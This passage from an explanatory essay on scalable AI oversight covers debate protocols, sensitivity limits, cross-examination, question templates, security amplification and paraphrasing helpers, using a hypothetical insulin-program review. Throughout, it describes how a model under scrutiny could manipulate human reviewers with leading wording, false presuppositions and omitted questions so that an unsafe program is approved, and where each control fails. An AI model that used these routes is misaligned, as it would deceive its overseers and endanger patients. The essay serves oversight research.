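Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a slightly different version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so an error in the mathematics is unlikely. The weak point is the assumption about human judgment, which the proof represents as an oracle that answers questions. They acknowledge that human judgment is fallible, and leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly.

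Later work suggests that a debate's verdict can depend on very few answers. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a judge needs to read only about 20 bits of the record when the input is a million bits long, and most of those bits give the location of the disputed step. The result concerns a judge who applies a fixed rule, and the paper leaves questions about human values for later research. If this result carries over to human judgment, overseers will need much less of people's time, but a debater could win by misleading people about the disputed step alone.

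### Letting the opponent overrule some answers

One possible repair is to let the opponent overrule a small share of people's answers. Suppose that overseers believe people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but don't know which ones. The opponent may then mark some questions and replace the answers to them, as long as

Pr(the opponent marks x) ≤ ε,

where x is a question drawn at random from some distribution μ, which describes how common each question is. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the first can win only with an argument that still holds after the opponent has changed the most damaging answers it is allowed to change.

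In the insulin debate, the opponent could mark the leading question about kidney patients and change the answer from "yes" to "no" without having to prove that the wording had misled anyone. But it could also change correct answers. If it may change one answer in ten, it can always defeat a claim that needs ten "yes" answers, even when the program is safe.

The first debater could protect a true claim by offering spare evidence. Suppose it supports each of the ten sub-claims with three separate checks, and two out of three are enough. The opponent would then have to overrule two of the 30 answers, both about the same sub-claim. If it could overrule only one, it could not defeat a safe program, but it could still correct a misleading answer wherever one check decided the result.

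There are too many possible questions for the opponent to list every one it might overrule. Overseers could instead save a frozen copy of the opponent and query it about each question separately. They could test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't exceed the limit. The copy would have to identify harmful questions without access to the later debate, which could be very difficult.

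It is also unclear which questions μ should describe. The natural distribution consists of questions that people ordinarily answer. The induced distribution consists of the questions that trained debaters put to people at the end of their debates. People might answer 99% of the natural questions correctly while the debaters mostly ask questions like the other 1%. If no question is more than Λ times as common in debates as in ordinary use, then

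error rate in debates ≤ Λε.

If people answer 1% of ordinary questions wrong and Λ = 50, they could answer half the questions in debates wrong. Leading wording could easily cause such a difference. Few ordinary questions about patient lists end in "don't they?", so an error rate measured on ordinary questions may poorly predict the error rate in debates.

Overseers can collect the induced questions by running the trained debaters. But to measure how often people get them wrong, overseers need the right answers, and for many important questions they have no independent source. A team of experts could spend much longer on a sample of the questions and provide the best available answers. The experts should work out the facts before they read the debaters' wording, since it might mislead them too. Further training would change the questions, so overseers would need to repeat the whole process.

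Zhang and colleagues require their error bound to hold after every possible dialogue, so they do not need to choose a distribution. Such a bound is safer but harder to establish, because overseers would need to know how often reviewers make mistakes on the most misleading question that could arise. This is more feasible if the set of permitted questions is small.

### Limiting how much depends on a few answers

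Another repair requires the first debater to use arguments that a few wrong answers cannot overturn. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the first debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. Both sides agree beforehand on a rule for combining the answers. The opponent wins immediately if it shows that the combined result is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise, the opponent picks one sub-claim at random for further debate, and a person judges the last sub-claim.

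Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. The insulin developers might similarly present 99 clinic trials and make a sub-claim for each one that it supports the program's safety. The program passes if at least 50 of the sub-claims are true.

Suppose only 40 of the sub-claims are true. To win a bare majority, the first debater has to steer people into answering "yes" to 10 false sub-claims. To show that two-thirds of the trials support the program, it has to do this for 26.

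The sensitivity rule can force it to aim for two-thirds. If the debater claims that m of the 99 sub-claims are true, at least m − 49 of these would have to be false to overturn the majority. In this case,

sensitivity = m / (m − 49).

Li and colleagues use a general measure, fractional block sensitivity, that reduces to this formula for a majority of 99.

| Sub-claims claimed true | Answers to steer if 40 are true | Changes that would overturn the result | Sensitivity |
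|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 15 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 20 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 26 | 17 | 3.9 |

With a limit of 4, a debater who claims 65 or fewer loses at once.

When people judge the sub-claims correctly, the rule makes lies easy to find. A debater who claims that 66 sub-claims are true when only 40 are has lied about 26, so checking one of the 66 at random exposes a lie 39% of the time. The chance of exposing a lie is always at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the sensitivity limit, or 25% for a limit of 4. With d levels of sub-claims, the minimum is 1/ρᵈ. For three levels and a limit of 4, it is 1 in 64, and overseers would need 191 debates for at least a 95% chance of catching the lie. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats people purely as an oracle can do substantially better.

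Steering can defeat these checks because the protocol treats people's answers as correct. If the debater words a false sub-claim so that people say yes to it, picking that sub-claim does not expose the lie. The rule still makes lying harder, because the debater has to mislead people about 26 of the 59 false sub-claims instead of 10.

How much harder the rule makes it to steer the result depends on whether the same wording works on many sub-claims. A phrase has to mislead people about 17% of the false sub-claims to produce a bare majority, and 44% to produce two-thirds, so the rule protects better against weak wording effects than strong ones. A single false presupposition could also affect every question. For example, "After the usual screening for kidney disease, did this clinic's trial go well?" would mislead people about every clinic if none of them had screened anyone. The rule limits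 how much the result depends on any few answers, but it doesn't check whether many answers are wrong for the same reason.

The original insulin claim can't meet a limit of 4 because it requires ten true sub-claims, which gives it a sensitivity of 10. Even an honest debater with a safe program would lose. Overseers could raise the limit to 10, but then one steered answer would be enough to get a dangerous program approved. So the rule offers the least protection for safety claims that a single fault can defeat.

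Prover-estimator debate depends on an equivalent condition called stability. It requires that if each answer to the sub-claims has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the combined result has at most a ρε probability of being wrong. With ρ = 4, errors of up to 5% in the answers lead to errors of up to 20% in the result, and at 25% the condition offers no protection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to ensure that an honest prover can win. Without it, an honest estimator can still win on average against false claims, but only as judged by people's answers. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and fixed the mistake.

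### Proofs with a single model

Debate may also fail if the opponent is too weak or isn't honest. Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) point out that debate assumes two evenly matched models, one of them honest. They replace the two debaters with one model that must prove its claim to a verifier.

The overseers start with a circuit, a fixed set of logical steps that determines the questions for people and how to combine the answers. In one version of the protocol, the model commits to a complete record of the questions and answers, using cryptography so that it can't change the record later. It then proves that this record leads to the claimed verdict. The verifier opens a few entries at random and puts those questions to people. In another version, the model also has to prove that it computed the selected questions correctly. Since the circuit determines the text of the questions, a model has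 less chance to steer people than in recursive debate, where it writes the sub-claims itself.

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the answers change. In the majority example, any 16 answers can change in a record with 66 "yes" answers without changing the result, while a single change may flip the result of a record with 50. Robustness lets the verifier check only a sample, because a few false entries can't change the verdict. It also means the computation can tolerate some human mistakes.

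But the checks compare the record with what people say, so they can catch a model that misreports people's answers, not people's own mistakes. Both kinds of error count toward the proportion of wrong answers that a verdict can tolerate. Suppose that limit is 10%. If people never make mistakes, 29 random checks give at least a 95% chance of exposing a record in which the model has falsified more than 10% of the entries. If people may be wrong on 4% of the questions, the checks must expose a model that falsifies more than 6%, and the verifier needs 49 of them for the same chance.

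A leading question in the circuit itself could use up the whole allowance. Suppose the overseers carelessly wrote "This clinic's trial went well, didn't it?" and the circuit repeated it for all 99 clinics. The wording could mislead people about far more than 10% of the trials, and further checks would produce the same mistaken answers. So the model could benefit from the wording even though it did not choose it.

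The approach also can't save effort on every kind of claim. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for all computations. If the verdict depends on every answer, the verifier may have to check them all, which is easy for the ten insulin sub-claims but not for ten thousand. A second kind of protocol needs only one query and does not require robustness, but it works only for oracles that follow a simple algebraic pattern. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with databases, and there is little reason to expect human answers to leading questions to follow such a pattern.

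### Ambiguous wording and cross-examination

A debater can also mislead people with an ambiguous phrase, as happened in OpenAI's early human studies. According to AISI, Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy in 2020.

Suppose the first debater says the insulin program "passed its tests on all relevant patients". A reviewer may assume that these patients include people with kidney disease. If the opponent objects that the tests left them out, the debater can answer that "relevant" meant adults with no other illness. If the opponent had objected to something else, the debater could have kept the broader meaning.

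Cross-examination makes it harder for a debater to change the meaning of an ambiguous statement later. The opponent questions a copy of the debater that has seen the debate only up to that statement. The copy has to explain "relevant" without knowing which meaning will be useful. If its answer differs from what the debater says later, the judge can see the contradiction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the copies as independent and unable to communicate. With a language model, overseers can achieve this by removing the earlier messages before asking the question.

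The same method could expose a false presupposition. If the debater asks whether the kidney-disease group is large enough, the opponent can ask a copy whether the group exists. If the copy says yes, the judge can look for the group in the patient list. If it says no, it contradicts what the debater's question assumed. But the opponent has to notice the presupposition first.

Cross-examination does much less against wording that is leading but clear. Every copy would give the same meaning for "The tests include patients with kidney disease, don't they?", and that consistency wouldn't make people any less likely to say yes. Holland and colleagues also describe a freedom to frame true claims, which cross-examination doesn't remove.

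Researchers have not yet confirmed in new experiments with people that cross-examination helps. AISI lists this as an open research problem and notes that more recent human debates, such as those in Michael et al. (2023), did not use cross-examination. Such an experiment is hard to design with human debaters, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state of mind and question them again. If AI systems debated before human judges, it would be easy to copy the debaters at an earlier point and question the copies.

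*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measures how often debate corrects judges who start with the wrong answer and how often it misleads judges who start with the right one. Researchers could use the same design to test cross-examination by comparing both rates with and without it. If ambiguous language misleads people and cross-examination prevents this, fewer judges should abandon correct answers in the debates with cross-examination.

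There is also little evidence on how people respond to small changes within an oversight protocol. AISI notes that these protocols depend on stability, and proposes experiments that make small changes and observe the effect on human participants. Adding "don't they?" to the last question of a debate would be one such change. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

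## How far do fixed templates and closed answers limit the model?

A template is a fixed sentence with slots, and the model may fill only the slots. Templates can keep a model from ending a question with "don't they?", but the model may still influence the verdict by choosing the template and what goes in the slots. Closed answers, which people choose from a fixed list such as "yes", "no" and "cannot tell", keep the model from reinterpreting what people say, but they can force people to give answers they don't mean.

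### Security amplification

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper on iterated amplification, has proposed a more ambitious way to restrict questions, called security amplification. The system breaks each question into simpler ones until every question a person sees is simple enough for overseers to have tested it for harmful effects.

The harm that concerned Christiano was an attack, meaning a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating with the rest of the system. A clever argument for sabotage would be an example. Adding more people doesn't help, because an argument that persuades one of them is likely to persuade the others. Christiano hopes that attacks have to be fairly complex. If k⁰ is the complexity of the hardest question left after all the breaking down, and kᴬ is the complexity of the simplest attack, people are safe when

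k⁰ < kᴬ.

To measure complexity, he imagines someone picking questions at random. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking the question Q, then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 100 million picks has a complexity of about 27 bits. Half the time, the imaginary person picks a large question and then one of the smaller questions that would help to answer it. This makes widely useful small questions more probable, and therefore simpler. For example, "Is nephropathy a kidney disease?" could help with reviews of many medical products. If every question breaks into 16 parts, a part is simpler than the question it came from when more than 32 equally likely questions could have led to it. Christiano does not think this definition is right and expects a better one to replace it.

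Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ (100 million) questions contains no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He doesn't know where between the two the danger begins. These are guesses about questions put to a thoughtful, well-briefed AI researcher, and no experiment supports them. Someone who tests a question every 30 seconds in a 40-hour week gets through about 200,000 a year, so testing 100 million would take one person about 500 years. Christiano expects deliberate searches to find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random testing, which could reduce the work to between six months and 50 years.

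Leading questions are harder to exclude than attacks because they can be very simple. "The tests include patients with kidney disease, don't they?" won't make anyone commit sabotage, but it may get a mistaken "yes". Such questions are common in ordinary English, so they have a high µ and a low complexity, and a limit that excludes elaborate manipulation would still allow them.

Overseers would therefore also have to test for wording effects, which requires more than one answer per question. Detecting even an effect as large as the one in the broken-glass experiment takes about 80 answers to each wording. For 100 million questions, that is eight billion answers, not counting answers to any neutral versions used for comparison.

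### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer in Christiano's work. A high-bandwidth overseer has 15 minutes to a day to read as much of the material as possible, and accepts requests in any wording. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a finite set and passes everything else along without looking at it. Christiano's figures of 10⁸ and 10³⁰ apply to the low-bandwidth overseer.

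Saunders converts the figures into text and images to show how little such a person would see. The range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a picture in 16 shades of grey. The neutral question about kidney patients has eight words and the version with "don't they?" has nine, so both fit within the lower limit of about 10 words.

The evidence a reviewer sees also counts towards the limit. A reviewer who reads the whole list of insulin test patients is a high-bandwidth overseer. A low-bandwidth overseer might see one diagnosis and answer "Is this a kidney disease?", while others combine the answers for all the patients, so that nobody sees the complete list.

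Saunders points out that if the set of inputs is finite, overseers could record the person's answer to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. If a system built on such a table could not do a task, then a low-bandwidth overseer could not do it either. A table would help with verification, though, because experts could take their time over the answers and correct them before any model used them. A model could still choose which entries to look up, but it could not pressure a tired reviewer.

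### Counting the questions

Templates seem much more restrictive than free text, but the number of possible questions grows quickly with each slot. Fifty templates with three slots, and 1,000 permitted entries for each slot, give

50 × 1,000³ = 5 × 10¹⁰ questions.

That is already 500 times Christiano's lower figure. The table compares this with some other designs, using his rate of 200,000 questions a year.

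| Design, with 50 templates | Possible questions | Years for one person to test each once |
|---|---|---|
| Two slots, 1,000 entries each | 5 × 10⁷ | 250 |
| Three slots, 100 entries each | 5 × 10⁷ | 250 |
| Three slots, 1,000 entries each | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 250,000 |
| One slot for any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 5 × 10⁹ | 25,000 |

With three slots, overseers could allow only about 125 entries in each to stay below 10⁸. A single free-text slot uses up that allowance almost immediately.

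Random testing of a large set is weak protection against a model that chooses its questions. Suppose that one question in 10,000 is badly misleading. Overseers who test 1,000 at random have a 90% chance of finding no such question, but a model that has learned which question misleads people can ask it in every review.

Overseers could save a great deal of work by testing templates and list entries separately, since fifty templates and three lists of 1,000 entries make only 3,050 items. But an entry that is harmless in one template may not be harmless in another. "The kidney-disease group" is harmless in "Does the patient list contain [group]?", because the question is whether the group exists. In "Did [group] stay within the safe range?", the same words presuppose that the group exists. Testing the wording alone can't show whether that is false, since it depends on which patients the developers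 tested.

### What templates leave to the model

Suppose overseers replace the model's freely worded questions about the insulin tests with the template "Does [document] list any patient with [condition]?" The model can no longer add a tag ending, describe the testing as "extensive" or ask how rare the overdoses were. If the overseers word the template well, it removes most of the leading phrases that a reader might notice.

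The model still has several ways to avoid the "no" about kidney patients:

| What the model controls | Question | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The document slot | Does the screening list include any patient with kidney disease? | It does, but the developers turned those patients away before the tests. |
| The condition slot | Does the patient list include any patient with past or present kidney disease? | One patient had a kidney infection as a child. |
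| A presupposition in a slot | Did the kidney-disease group stay within the safe range? | The group doesn't exist, so neither "yes" nor "no" is right. |
| The choice of template | Does the test report mention kidney disease? | It does, as a reason for excluding patients. |

The correct answer to each of these questions, except the one about the group, is "yes". A reviewer would have to notice that the answer doesn't support the sub-claim.

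Overseers can close some of these gaps by restricting the slots. They could take conditions from a standard list of diagnoses, fix the document in advance, and let the model fill a group slot only with a group that appears in the test database. They could also assign a template to each sub-claim themselves. Each step makes the question safer but leaves the model with less to do, and if overseers fix the template and every slot, they have written the question themselves.

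Templates also make presuppositions easier to handle. With free text, someone has to look for presuppositions in every new question. A template has the same ones each time, so overseers can identify them once and attach a preliminary question that checks them. For example, whenever the model uses "Did [group] stay within the safe range?", the software could first ask whether the patient list contains anyone in that group. This would not catch assumptions inside a free-text slot, which is another reason to fill slots from lists.

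Some sub-claims will not fit any template. Overseers should treat these as unverified, like sub-claims whose questions reviewers reject. Otherwise the model could gain by stating a false sub-claim in a form that no template covers.

### Closed answers

Closed answers also keep the model from interpreting the reviewer's reply. Suppose a reviewer writes in free text, "I found one patient who might have kidney disease, but I'm not sure he was in the final tests." Someone has to turn this into a result, and if the model under scrutiny does it, the result could be "yes". With a closed answer, the reviewer decides which answer fits, and a simple program can apply the rule for combining answers. Overseers can also compare answers from different reviewers directly.

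Closed answers may force people to choose one they don't believe. If the test log is missing two weeks of data, a reviewer can't truthfully answer "yes" or "no" to "Did the program ever exceed the maximum dose?" A closed list also gives whoever writes it another way to steer people. They may take the options as a hint, as in the television experiment, and a model can favour one option directly, as GPT-5 did with its "recommended" labels. Overseers should therefore write the options themselves or use the same ones for every question.

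A "cannot tell" option lets reviewers report that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Suppose 40 of 100 reviewers can't find the answer in the log, and half of them guess "yes" when they have to choose. That gives 20 "yes" answers with no basis. If half of the 40 choose "cannot tell" instead and the rest guess as before, 10 such answers remain. These figures are invented, but people do use such an option. When Speckmann and Unkelbach paid students for accuracy, the main change was that the students chose "don't know" more often.

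"Cannot tell" is different from "The question assumes something false". A reviewer who can't find any kidney patients may not know whether they are missing or listed under another name, and can report this doubt by answering "cannot tell". To reject the question, the reviewer must be confident enough to say that the group doesn't exist. If both answers were offered, overseers could tell whether to supply more evidence or correct the question.

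If the answer is "cannot tell" or the question is rejected, overseers should leave the sub-claim unverified and ask for clearer evidence. If they treated "cannot tell" as a "no", an opposing model could defeat a safe program by asking about evidence that nobody can follow. Overseers should also limit how often either side can cause a delay this way.

### Scripts for human interviewers

Police officers and social workers have used scripts for decades to interview children about suspected abuse. Their experience provides some evidence about what fixed wording can achieve, although a child describing an event is very different from a reviewer checking a document. In *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness of investigative interviews with children*, Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007) review research on a script they helped to develop at the US National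 Institute of Child Health and Human Development. Interviewers begin with open requests such as "Tell me everything that happened" and leave yes-or-no questions until late. The script discourages suggestive questions, which either signal the expected answer or assume something the child hasn't said.

By these standards, "Do the tests include patients with kidney disease?" is a risky question, even without a tag ending. Lamb and colleagues explain that an open question makes people recall information, while a closed one often lets them pick an option the interviewer suggested. Laboratory and field studies have found more errors in answers to closed questions. This is a reason for caution about closed answers when reviewers work partly from memory, but it matters less when they can look up the fact.

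Overseers could borrow the script's order of questions. A reviewer might first answer "Which medical conditions does the patient list record?" and only then say whether kidney disease is among them. The written answer would stay on record, but only the closed answer would count towards the verdict. Interviewers also tell children beforehand that they may say "I don't know" or "I don't understand" and may correct the interviewer, which fits oversight well too.

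Training alone did little to change how interviewers asked questions. *The Effects of Intensive Training and Ongoing Supervision* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2002) compared 96 interviews that 21 experienced investigators in Israel conducted after training with 96 similar interviews they had conducted in the previous six months. The table gives the average number of questions or requests of each type per interview, before and after training.

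| Training | Open requests | Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions | Suggestive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles only | 5.2 → 5.8 | 29.8 → 30.6 | 9.5 → 6.1 |
| Principles and a scripted opening | 5.3 → 5.8 | 27.8 → 33.0 | 6.4 → 7.6 |
| Full script, monthly seminars, individual feedback | 4.5 → 18.9 | 24.3 → 8.1 | 7.0 → 3.9 |
| Full script, monthly seminars | 7.0 → 19.6 | 26.8 → 12.7 | 9.5 → 7.4 |

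The full script cut the number of closed questions by at least half, while a script for the opening alone had no such effect on the rest of the interview. The differences between the groups in suggestive questions could be due to chance. Interviewers with a script still had to word many follow-up questions themselves, so they could still suggest answers. A model that has to use templates for its main questions but may clarify them in its own words would also be able to do this.

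The study can't separate the effect of the script from that of supervision, because both groups with the full script also attended monthly seminars. Supervision clearly mattered, since Lamb and colleagues report in the 2007 review that the same interviewers went back to using fewer open requests and more closed questions within six months of its ending. Practice with feedback may also reduce suggestive questions more than a script does. In *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children* (2022), police officers who had practised on simulated children with feedback asked 1.8 suggestive questions per real interview, down from 6.2, a narrowly significant drop.

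Software that rejected every question that didn't match a template would stop a model from drifting away from it. An instruction to follow a style is much weaker. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot, wrote questions for 40 children aged six to eight who had watched a short video, and untrained university students interviewed another 38. Both were told to try to always use open questions, but 63% of the model's questions were closed, compared with 58% of the students'. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but only fixed text guarantees the wording.

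Sun and colleagues also found that closed questions do not always produce less accurate answers. They compared the recommended types (open questions and those beginning with words such as "what" or "when") with all other types, most of which were closed. The recommended questions produced more correct details per question but also more incorrect ones, and about one detail in ten was wrong in both groups.

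The human interviewers had no reason to want a false answer, so these studies are about accidental leading. They suggest that fixed wording can prevent much of it. A model that earns more reward for "yes" answers would try to steer answers through whatever the script left open.

### What small questions leave out

Scripts can also leave out useful things. According to *Improving Interviews with Children in Abuse Cases* (2026), the original interview script placed too little emphasis on building rapport and offering emotional support, which contributed to its revision. *Expert interviewers' approach to navigating forensic interviews* (2024) describes how experienced interviewers adapt the rules when a teenager is reluctant to talk. One recalled that beginners are too busy composing the next question to adapt the rules this way.

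Low-bandwidth oversight faces a similar objection. People have tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't put into words, and they may need to see a whole problem to use it. A translator who sees only fragments of a French sentence will translate it badly. A kidney specialist who reads a patient's full record may sense that the doses look wrong before being able to say why, but can't do this when only answering "Is this a kidney disease?" about one diagnosis at a time. Saunders credits this argument to Wei Dai, another participant in the debate about Christiano's proposal, and concludes that a low-bandwidth system would not really learn to reason as people do. It would learn reasoning that people had to work out explicitly.

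Christiano accepts that the system would lose some abilities, but replies that it could still consult outside sources, such as human translators, if it learned to do so safely. He also thinks small questions can achieve more than people expect. In a game he played three times, two debaters disagreed about what a picture showed. One might say it was a cat because it had pointed ears, then defend this with a claim about the angle between two lines. They continued until they disagreed about a single pixel, and the judge looked only at that pixel. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily.

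A commenter on Saunders's essay replied that this works only if the judge can explicitly understand the difference between the two possibilities. People can tell two similar faces apart in photographs without knowing which features they are using, so they might not be able to break the judgment into smaller claims. Three informal games can't show how common such cases are. In the insulin review, checking a patient list is easy to divide into small questions, but deciding whether a pattern of doses makes medical sense may not be.

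Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems with low-bandwidth overseers could compete with systems trained in other ways. If they were much less capable, developers would have little reason to use them. Saunders became more doubtful about the proposal once he understood how small the questions had to be, though he remained somewhat optimistic that further work would help. Another commenter thought that explicit reasoning in small steps would be easier to predict than human intuition and could outperform it if the budget was large enough, but later became less confident because such tiny tasks would need an enormous amount of structure to connect them.

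Commenters also discussed a compromise in which a high-bandwidth system designs the set of small questions and a low-bandwidth system uses them. The high-bandwidth system would handle far fewer inputs than if it did all the work, so it would have fewer chances to encounter an attack. But if an attack succeeded, the resulting questions might mislead the people who checked them.

Overseers of the insulin program could use templates and closed answers for facts that reviewers can look up, and also have a kidney specialist read a few complete patient records before seeing any of the model's questions. If the specialist noticed a fault that no template covered, the overseers would know which question was missing.

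## Does it help if someone else writes or rewrites the questions?

Having someone other than the model being checked write the final wording removes most leading phrases, but it does less about presuppositions and little about missing questions. Overseers could have a trusted weaker model paraphrase each question, or write a new one from the sub-claim without seeing the original. They could also avoid telling the weaker model which answer the model being checked is steering toward, or let the reviewer ask the questions. No published study appears to have compared people's answers to leading verification questions before and after another author rewrote them. The closest evidence comes from questionnaires and from experiments in which a judge questions an AI adviser.

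The table shows how each arrangement would affect the insulin review.

| Source of steering | Helper paraphrases | Helper writes from the sub-claim | Helper also doesn't know the favoured answer | Reviewer asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "don't they?" ending | Usually goes | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| A false presupposition in the question | Stays | Goes, unless the sub-claim contains it | Goes, unless the sub-claim contains it | Goes, unless the reviewer picks it up from the model |
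| No question about kidney disease | Stays | Stays, if the model wrote the sub-claims | Stays, if the model wrote the sub-claims | Stays, if the reviewer doesn't think of it |
| The new author's own slant | Possible | Possible | Possible, but harder to aim | The reviewer's own assumptions |

### Paraphrasing the original question

A helper that paraphrases "The tests include patients with kidney disease, don't they?" can drop "don't they?" without losing any information. But if it paraphrases "Is the kidney-disease group large enough?", it may write "Does the kidney-disease group have enough patients?", which still assumes that the group exists. An accurate paraphrase keeps that assumption because it is part of the question's meaning. Similarly, a question about "kidney or liver disease" will still combine two facts after it is paraphrased, and a set of nine questions that avoids the subject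 of kidneys will still avoid it.

Training could make this worse. If developers reward the model based on people's answers to the paraphrased questions, tag endings no longer increase its reward, but presuppositions and omissions still do. The model would then learn the kinds of steering that paraphrasing doesn't remove.

Language models paraphrase well by ordinary standards. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had GPT-4 reword questions on subjects such as euthanasia. They read 657 English paraphrases on controversial subjects and found only three that changed the meaning. In one of the three, one version asked whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship and the other asked whether doing so was its "responsibility".

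A stricter standard rejects many more paraphrases. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reused some of these questions and kept 89 of 108 pairs of originals and paraphrases. Its fixed rules excluded paraphrases that changed a question's scope or strength, such as by replacing "citizens" with "everyone" or "should" with "necessary". Some of the 19 rejected pairs may have been harmless, but verification needs the stricter standard because "Should the program lower the dose?" and "Is it necessary for the program to lower the dose?" can have different correct answers.

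Small wording changes can also add up if they all shift answers in the same direction. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), language models answered official and paraphrased versions of the 62 items in the Political Compass, an online test of political views. Their answers to individual items remained strongly related across versions, but in English, four models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 points in the same direction on the economic scale, which runs from −10 to 10. Because the respondents were models, we can infer little about people from the size of the shift. Still, the result suggests overseers should check a helper's paraphrases as a set as well as one at a time.

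### Writing a new question from the sub-claim

A helper that sees only the sub-claim "The tests included patients with kidney disease", and not the model's question, can't copy a tag ending or misleading phrase from that question. But if the sub-claim is "The program performed well in the kidney-disease group", the helper may write a question that also assumes the tests included such a group. The model also still determines what gets checked, unless overseers write the sub-claims or at least set the topics.

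Rewriting a question can change what it asks. In *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent*, Yun, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT and GPT-3 to produce 178 variants of eight questions about depression. A psychologist ranked and filtered them, and the team also removed any that touched on suicide, which left 67. Some of these still differed in meaning from the originals. One variant of "How often have you felt depressed?" asked about changes in sleep patterns, and a question about feeling unhappy became one about feeling unhappy "more frequently than usual". Someone who is unhappy every day could truthfully answer "always" to the original and "never" to the variant.

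The questionnaire still worked when people got variants. The study began with 105 people, who answered either the standard questions or the variants daily for two weeks. In every group, the results correlated at 0.80 or more with a separate depression questionnaire. The answers to the eight questions agreed with one another somewhat less when people got variants (Cronbach's alpha was 0.65, compared with 0.76 for the standard questions). A depression score combines eight answers about one condition, so a question that drifts towards sleep still contributes something. But a verification question often has to settle one fact alone, and an answer about liver patients can't make up for a missing answer about kidney patients.

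In the study by Adhikari and colleagues, GPT-4o changed the meaning of its own statements when it tried to improve them. It turned a statement that the government's policies effectively address the nation's key problems into one that "some" policies effectively address economic, healthcare and educational challenges. Many people could reject the first and accept the second. The revisions were meant to remove ambiguity, but experts' ratings for clarity fell from 3.61 to 2.95 out of 5. One expert complained that the revised statements covered two things at once.

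Whether a rewrite helps depends on how often the helper makes such mistakes. Suppose that people mistakenly answer "yes" about a false sub-claim at a rate n with neutral wording and l with leading wording. The helper removes the leading wording, but in a share m of cases it changes the question so much that "yes" becomes the correct answer. For example, it asks about the list of patients whom the developers screened instead of the list of those they tested. Rewriting then reduces mistaken approvals only if

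m < (l − n) / (1 − n).

With the broken-glass rates of 14% and 32%, the helper can change up to 21% of the questions in this way before it does more harm than good. If leading wording adds only five points, the limit is 6%. So rewriting helps least when reviewers have clear evidence, because wording then has little effect but the helper's mistakes still do harm.

### Hiding the favoured answer

A helper might slant its questions in favour of the model under scrutiny even if nobody asks it to. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which sycophancy increased as users went from asking a question to making a statement to expressing conviction. *SWAY* (2026) describes similar experiments in which first-person phrasing increased sycophancy. These experiments measured how models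 answer, and the questions a helper writes might not show the same pattern. Still, it is riskier to give a helper the wording "We are confident that our tests include patients with kidney disease" than "whether the tests include patients with kidney disease".

Overseers could hide the favoured answer by giving the helper two statements in random order, one that the tests included kidney patients and one that they didn't. The helper would write a question to decide between them without knowing which statement the model had made. This should also make it harder for a helper to favour the model deliberately.

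Even when the answer is hidden, the helper can often guess it. For example, developers who want approval for an insulin program are unlikely to claim that they left out kidney patients. Hiding the answer works better for sub-claims where either answer could suit the developers, such as whether the program reads blood sugar every five minutes or every fifteen.

A helper that can't guess which answer would help the model under scrutiny may still have habits that favour one side. If it begins every question with "Can you confirm that", it encourages "yes" answers. This helps the model every time if "yes" always supports the claim, so overseers would also have to vary which answer supports the claim.

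### Can a weaker model write a fair question?

Writing a fair question requires some understanding of the sub-claim. Suppose the sub-claim is "The tests included patients with an eGFR below 30". eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and a value below 30 means they work very poorly. A helper that knows only that low values are bad might ask "Did the tests include patients with reduced kidney function?" If the lowest eGFR among the patients was 55, the correct answer is "yes", although the sub-claim is false. The question is misleading even though the helper didn't intend it to be and used no leading phrase.

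Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a weaker model questioned a stronger one and then accepted or rejected its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this well on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. It accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's initial correct answers and 15% of its initial wrong ones, excluding cases where Sonnet changed its answer. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. That difference could be chance, but either way, Haiku's approval was not evidence that an answer to these harder questions was right.

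Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may challenge only the claims it partly understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when it questioned GPT-5.5 on the same exam, accepting 73% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones. In these simulations the same model asked the questions and judged the replies, so we can't tell how many errors came from poor questions.

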